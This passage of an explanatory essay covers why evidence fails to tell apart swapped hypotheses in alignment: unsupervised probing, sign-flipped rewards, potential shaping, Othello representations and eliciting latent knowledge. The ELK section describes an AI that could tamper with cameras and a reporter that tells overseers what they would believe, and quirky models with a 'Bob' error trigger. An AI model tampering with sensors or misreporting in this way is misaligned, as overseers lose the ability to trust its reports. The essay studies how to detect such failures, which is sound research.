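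*Cluster normalisation*, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), tries to remove prominent distractions before the search begins. This could remove "Banana" and "Shed", but the most prominent remaining feature might still not be knowledge.

### What a pretrained model adds

More recent methods rely on the model's existing associations with the labels. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a pretrained model label a set of questions and corrects any contradictions. It then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one group, uses it to relabel the remaining group, and repeats this for each group. The aim is to produce labels that are consistent and predict each other well.

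Predicting each other well doesn't break the swap between true and false, because a fully reversed set of labels can have the same regularity. What breaks it is the starting point. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct label of the first question a probability of 0.8. Suppose also that it continues whatever pattern it has seen with a probability of 0.9 per question. For ten questions, the correct labels and the reversed ones have probabilities of

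$$0.8 \times 0.9^9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 0.9^9$$

The correct labels are four times as probable as the reversed ones, and would remain so after a thousand questions. In practice a model is probably worse at continuing reversed labels, which would increase the ratio, but that difference also comes from pretraining.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses such methods as searches for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. It reports that several have matched training on correct labels. The search itself uses no labels, but the paper calls the overall process semi-supervised because it includes the pretrained model. People supplied the missing information when they wrote the text the model learned from. That information is useful where the text is reliable, but if the model assigns a higher probability to a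 popular misconception than to the truth, the search may well select the misconception.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

A similar swap is possible with goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner, which includes all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$.

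Define the opposite planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 3 to her, coffee is worth 1, and she picks the higher value. Or perhaps tea is worth −3, coffee is worth −1, and she picks the lower value. Watching her choose among other drinks, or in other cafés, won't show which account is right, because both predict the same choice every time.

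The swap doesn't affect predictions of Ann's behaviour as long as the reward and the planner change sign together. It becomes dangerous when something else uses the reward without the planner. An assistant that inferred −3 for tea and −1 for coffee, and tried to get Ann the drink with the higher value, would bring her coffee. A probe that isn't rotated along with a network's coordinates fails in much the same way, although Armstrong and Mindermann don't make this comparison.

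The perverse account is barely more complicated than the sensible one, so complexity gives little reason to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and the planner, and the perverse account needs only two extra minus signs. Some useless accounts are probably even simpler than the sensible one, which has to specify Ann's biases and how strong each one is. In one useless account, Ann values nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. The argument that these are simpler is qualitative, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account.

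Without assumptions about the planner, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible. Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone.

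### Changes of reward that leave the best policy alone

Even if an observer knows that an agent is rational, many reward functions fit its behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the main family of them. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. If an action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, change the reward to

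$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent receives the potential of each state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole episode everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect, so the best policy stays the same. This is *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

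Engineers use shaping to speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards as hints along the way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a hint that was not based on a potential. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a reward for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential based on distance, the penalty in the second half of each circle would have cancelled the reward from the first half.

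An overseer who infers a reward from behaviour cannot detect shaping that leaves the behaviour unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of reward are undetectable from each kind of evidence, even in unlimited amounts. The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment.

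| Evidence | Changes of reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| The choices of an agent that errs less often when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
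| Noisy comparisons of any parts of episodes | Only changes to impossible steps |

Noise in a person's choices can reveal the scale of their rewards. If one episode has a total reward of 2 and another has 1, a person who never errs always prefers the first, and would still do so if both totals doubled. In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person prefers the first 73% of the time, and 88% of the time after the doubling. But these frequencies reveal the scale only if people's mistakes follow that model.

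An undetected change matters only if the intended use depends on it. Skalse and colleagues count a data source as good enough for an application if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in that application. Most of the sources they study meet this condition when the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, but they may not meet it in a new environment.

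### A bonus that nobody repays

A robot can leave a warehouse by a ramp, for a reward of 3, or by a lift. Pressing the lift button gives a reward of 2 and puts the robot in the lift, and one more step, with no reward, takes it outside. If the potential is 5 in the lift and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting, the shaped reward is 2 + 5 = 7 for pressing the button and −5 for stepping out of the lift. The total for the lift is still 2, so the ramp is still the better route.

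Suppose a learning program has stored this shaped reward as a list of actions and their values, with 7 for pressing the button. Builders then replace the lift with a door that leads straight outside, and the same button opens it. The robot never enters the lift, so the 5 is never subtracted.

| Route | True total | Learned total before the change | Learned total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
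| Ramp | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Button | 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 |

Before the change, nobody could have distinguished the learned reward from the true one by watching a perfectly rational robot, however long they watched. After the change, the learned reward favours the wrong route because the bonus was attached to the action, when it depended on where the action led. The shaping formula still works if the bonus is recalculated for the new door, which gives 2 + 0 = 2.

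Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version of this argument. They propose learning a reward that depends only on the current state, with a separate term to absorb the shaping. In their experiments, rewards learned this way still led to good or nearly good behaviour after the environment changed, while those learned without the restriction failed. Their guarantee requires a technical condition on how states connect. It also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, which behaviour in a single environment can't confirm.

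Chance outcomes create a similar problem. Suppose an action leads to a clean floor or a wet floor with equal probability. A reward of 2 for either floor has the same average as a reward of 5 for a clean floor and −1 for a wet one, so both lead to the same choices. If the action later leads to the wet floor every time, it is worth 2 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the evidence cannot distinguish such rewards, the learned reward can imply almost anything for actions whose effects have changed.

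### What is so and what a human would believe

The hardest of these swaps concerns reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security cameras will show. ARC worries that some plans "could tamper with the cameras" (quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). The predictor may represent the tampering internally even though the images look normal. So the developers train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

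The intended reporter translates what the predictor represents, but training might instead produce one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe.

| Situation | What is so | What a human would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, cameras working | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, cameras showing a fake image | Stolen | Safe |

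The two reporters agree on every case that humans can check, so adding more of these cases cannot distinguish them. As Scott Alexander points out on the blog Astral Codex Ten, training then does not favour either one. Adding cases like the third can make things worse, because if the people labelling the data are fooled too, they will mark "safe" as correct and train the reporter to give that false answer.

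Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. They propose a method, then try to imagine a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. The table gives the idea behind several of these proposals and the objections to them.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Prefer the simplest reporter | The predictor's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them takes a longer program than imitating a human |
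| Prefer the reporter that needs the least computation | Translating may take more computation than working out what a human would conclude |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the predicted images | The reporter may reconstruct the images from other parts of the predictor |
| Require consistent answers to related questions | The imagined human's beliefs may be just as consistent |
| Give the human labellers AI assistants | The reporter may imitate a human with assistants, whom cleverer tampering could still fool |

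These counterexamples are possible, but nobody has shown that ordinary training usually leads to one of them. A preference for simplicity may well work for a predictor whose concepts resemble ours. Burns and colleagues therefore study the problem through experiments on current models, while ARC wants a method that can't fail.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes trained on labelled examples without Bob could often read the correct answer when Bob was present and the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the difficult case is when people can't tell that the model's output is wrong, and here the experimenters knew all the correct answers and had added the errors themselves.

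### A harmless swap in Othello

Some swaps are harmless, such as one in the transformer, mentioned earlier, that came to represent the Othello board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes identified discs as black or white more accurately than linear probes did. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right 90.8% of the time in the first layer and 99.5% in the last.

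The translation is simple. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the colour is

$$c = m\,t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can't multiply two quantities it reads from the activations, which explains why it had trouble with black and white. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate perfectly, and the sequence of moves settles that.

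Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so the network can label discs "mine" or "yours" and predict legal moves without representing which player is Black. An overseer who read "mine" as "black" throughout would get every disc's colour wrong on White's turns. Unlike the reporter's ambiguity, this mistake is easy to find, because the overseer can see which colour is to move and check the translation against the board.

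Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network.

### What breaks a swap

The limit on more data of the same kind follows from Bayes' rule. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two hypotheses, such as the two reporters, and let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be independent observations. Then

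$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(H_2 \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid H_1)}{P(d_i \mid H_2)}$$

If a swap leaves the probability of every observation unchanged, each observation multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 1. Someone who starts out thinking that one hypothesis is four times as probable as the other will still think so after a million observations, and any greater confidence comes from something other than those observations.

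A trusted label is the easiest way to break a swap, but it doesn't work for every swap. A few labelled questions can show which side of a CCS probe means "true". Showing that the probe follows the truth rather than Alice's opinion also requires questions that Alice gets wrong. For the diamond, the label has to come from someone who knows what happened to it, not just what the cameras showed.

Interventions can provide such cases. Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's opinions at random, which made the opinions independent of the truth and showed what the probes were detecting. Developers could likewise remove the diamond, fake the camera images, and check the reporter's answer. If the reporter imitates someone watching the cameras, its wrong answer would expose it. A right answer would be weaker evidence, because the reporter might imitate someone who knows about this kind of staged theft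 but would miss a cleverer one.

An intervention can also settle the sign of a goal inside an AI system. An overseer who has found where the system stores the value of each outcome can raise one value and see whether the system then seeks that outcome or avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. We can't edit people's values, so for them the sign still has to come from an assumption about what they want.

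Changing the environment makes some swaps detectable but not others. In the rebuilt warehouse, a rational robot with the true reward takes the ramp and one with the learned reward presses the button, so a single observation tells them apart. Ann's choices, however, would be the same under both accounts in any café.

Combining sources of evidence helps only when they miss different things. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources detects some change of reward that the other misses, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone. For example, the expected total reward of each action reveals potential shaping but not the movement of reward between chance outcomes, while the exact totals of individual episodes reveal that movement but miss some shaping. Similarly, a second camera adds nothing if the same tampering would fake both images, but a scale under the diamond might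 help.
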